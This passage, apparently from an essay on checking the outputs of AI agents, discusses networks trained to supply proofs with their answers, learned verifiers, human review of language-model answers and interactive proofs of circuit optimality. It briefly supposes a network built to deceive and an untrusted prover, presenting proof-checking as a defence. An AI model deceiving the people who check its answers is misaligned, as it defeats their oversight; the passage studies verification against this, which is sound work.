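The network that was trained only on answers is right most often, but a user can't tell which two answers in a thousand are wrong. The last network gives the user a proof 96% of the time, and the user can be certain of every answer that passes. This certainty holds for every input and every network, even one built to deceive. The 96% is an average over the kind of numbers used in the test and could be much lower for others.

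The method needs a separate checker for each task, and Amit and colleagues also train a separate network for each task. Many tasks have no known checker. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies checkers learned from examples of correct reasoning. The aim is a checker that, on most problems of a given kind, accepts no false argument, which is weaker than a guarantee for every problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers people who review a language model's answers, whose mistakes can let a false answer pass even if the method of checking is sound.

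An agent needs more than correct answers to be good. The exhaustive chess program could prove that its moves are perfect, but it would lose on time before finishing the proof. Checking answers also doesn't measure how often a program fails to answer, and a program that proves one answer in a hundred can be as trustworthy as one that proves them all. Checking answers therefore can't rule out a much better program unless the designer also measures speed and the share of questions answered.

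### An interactive proof of optimality

A checker can sometimes use questions to confirm a claim that has no known short proof. Suppose two balls look identical to a colour-blind person, and a friend says they are different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. A friend who can see a difference will always answer correctly, while one who is bluffing has to guess and has less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row.

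In an interactive proof, the checker must be fast, but the prover may have unlimited computing power. If the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the checker, and if it is false, no prover has more than a small chance of doing so. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, cites Adi Shamir's 1992 proof that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. *iSMC* (2026) describes a model checker that certifies its results interactively. A model checker determines whether a system meets a specification by examining the states the system can reach.

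Shamir's theorem also applies to bounded optimality on a finite machine. If the simulator is compact, the problem of deciding whether a circuit is at least as good as every other circuit of at most s gates is in coNP^PP, and therefore in PSPACE. A fast checker could then become almost certain that a circuit is optimal by questioning a prover it doesn't trust, without examining the other circuits itself.

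This removes the checker's difficulty but not the prover's. The prover must answer questions about sums with exponentially many terms, which together cover every rival circuit and every episode. No known method could compute those answers in a reasonable time for a machine of any useful size, so nobody could act as the prover.
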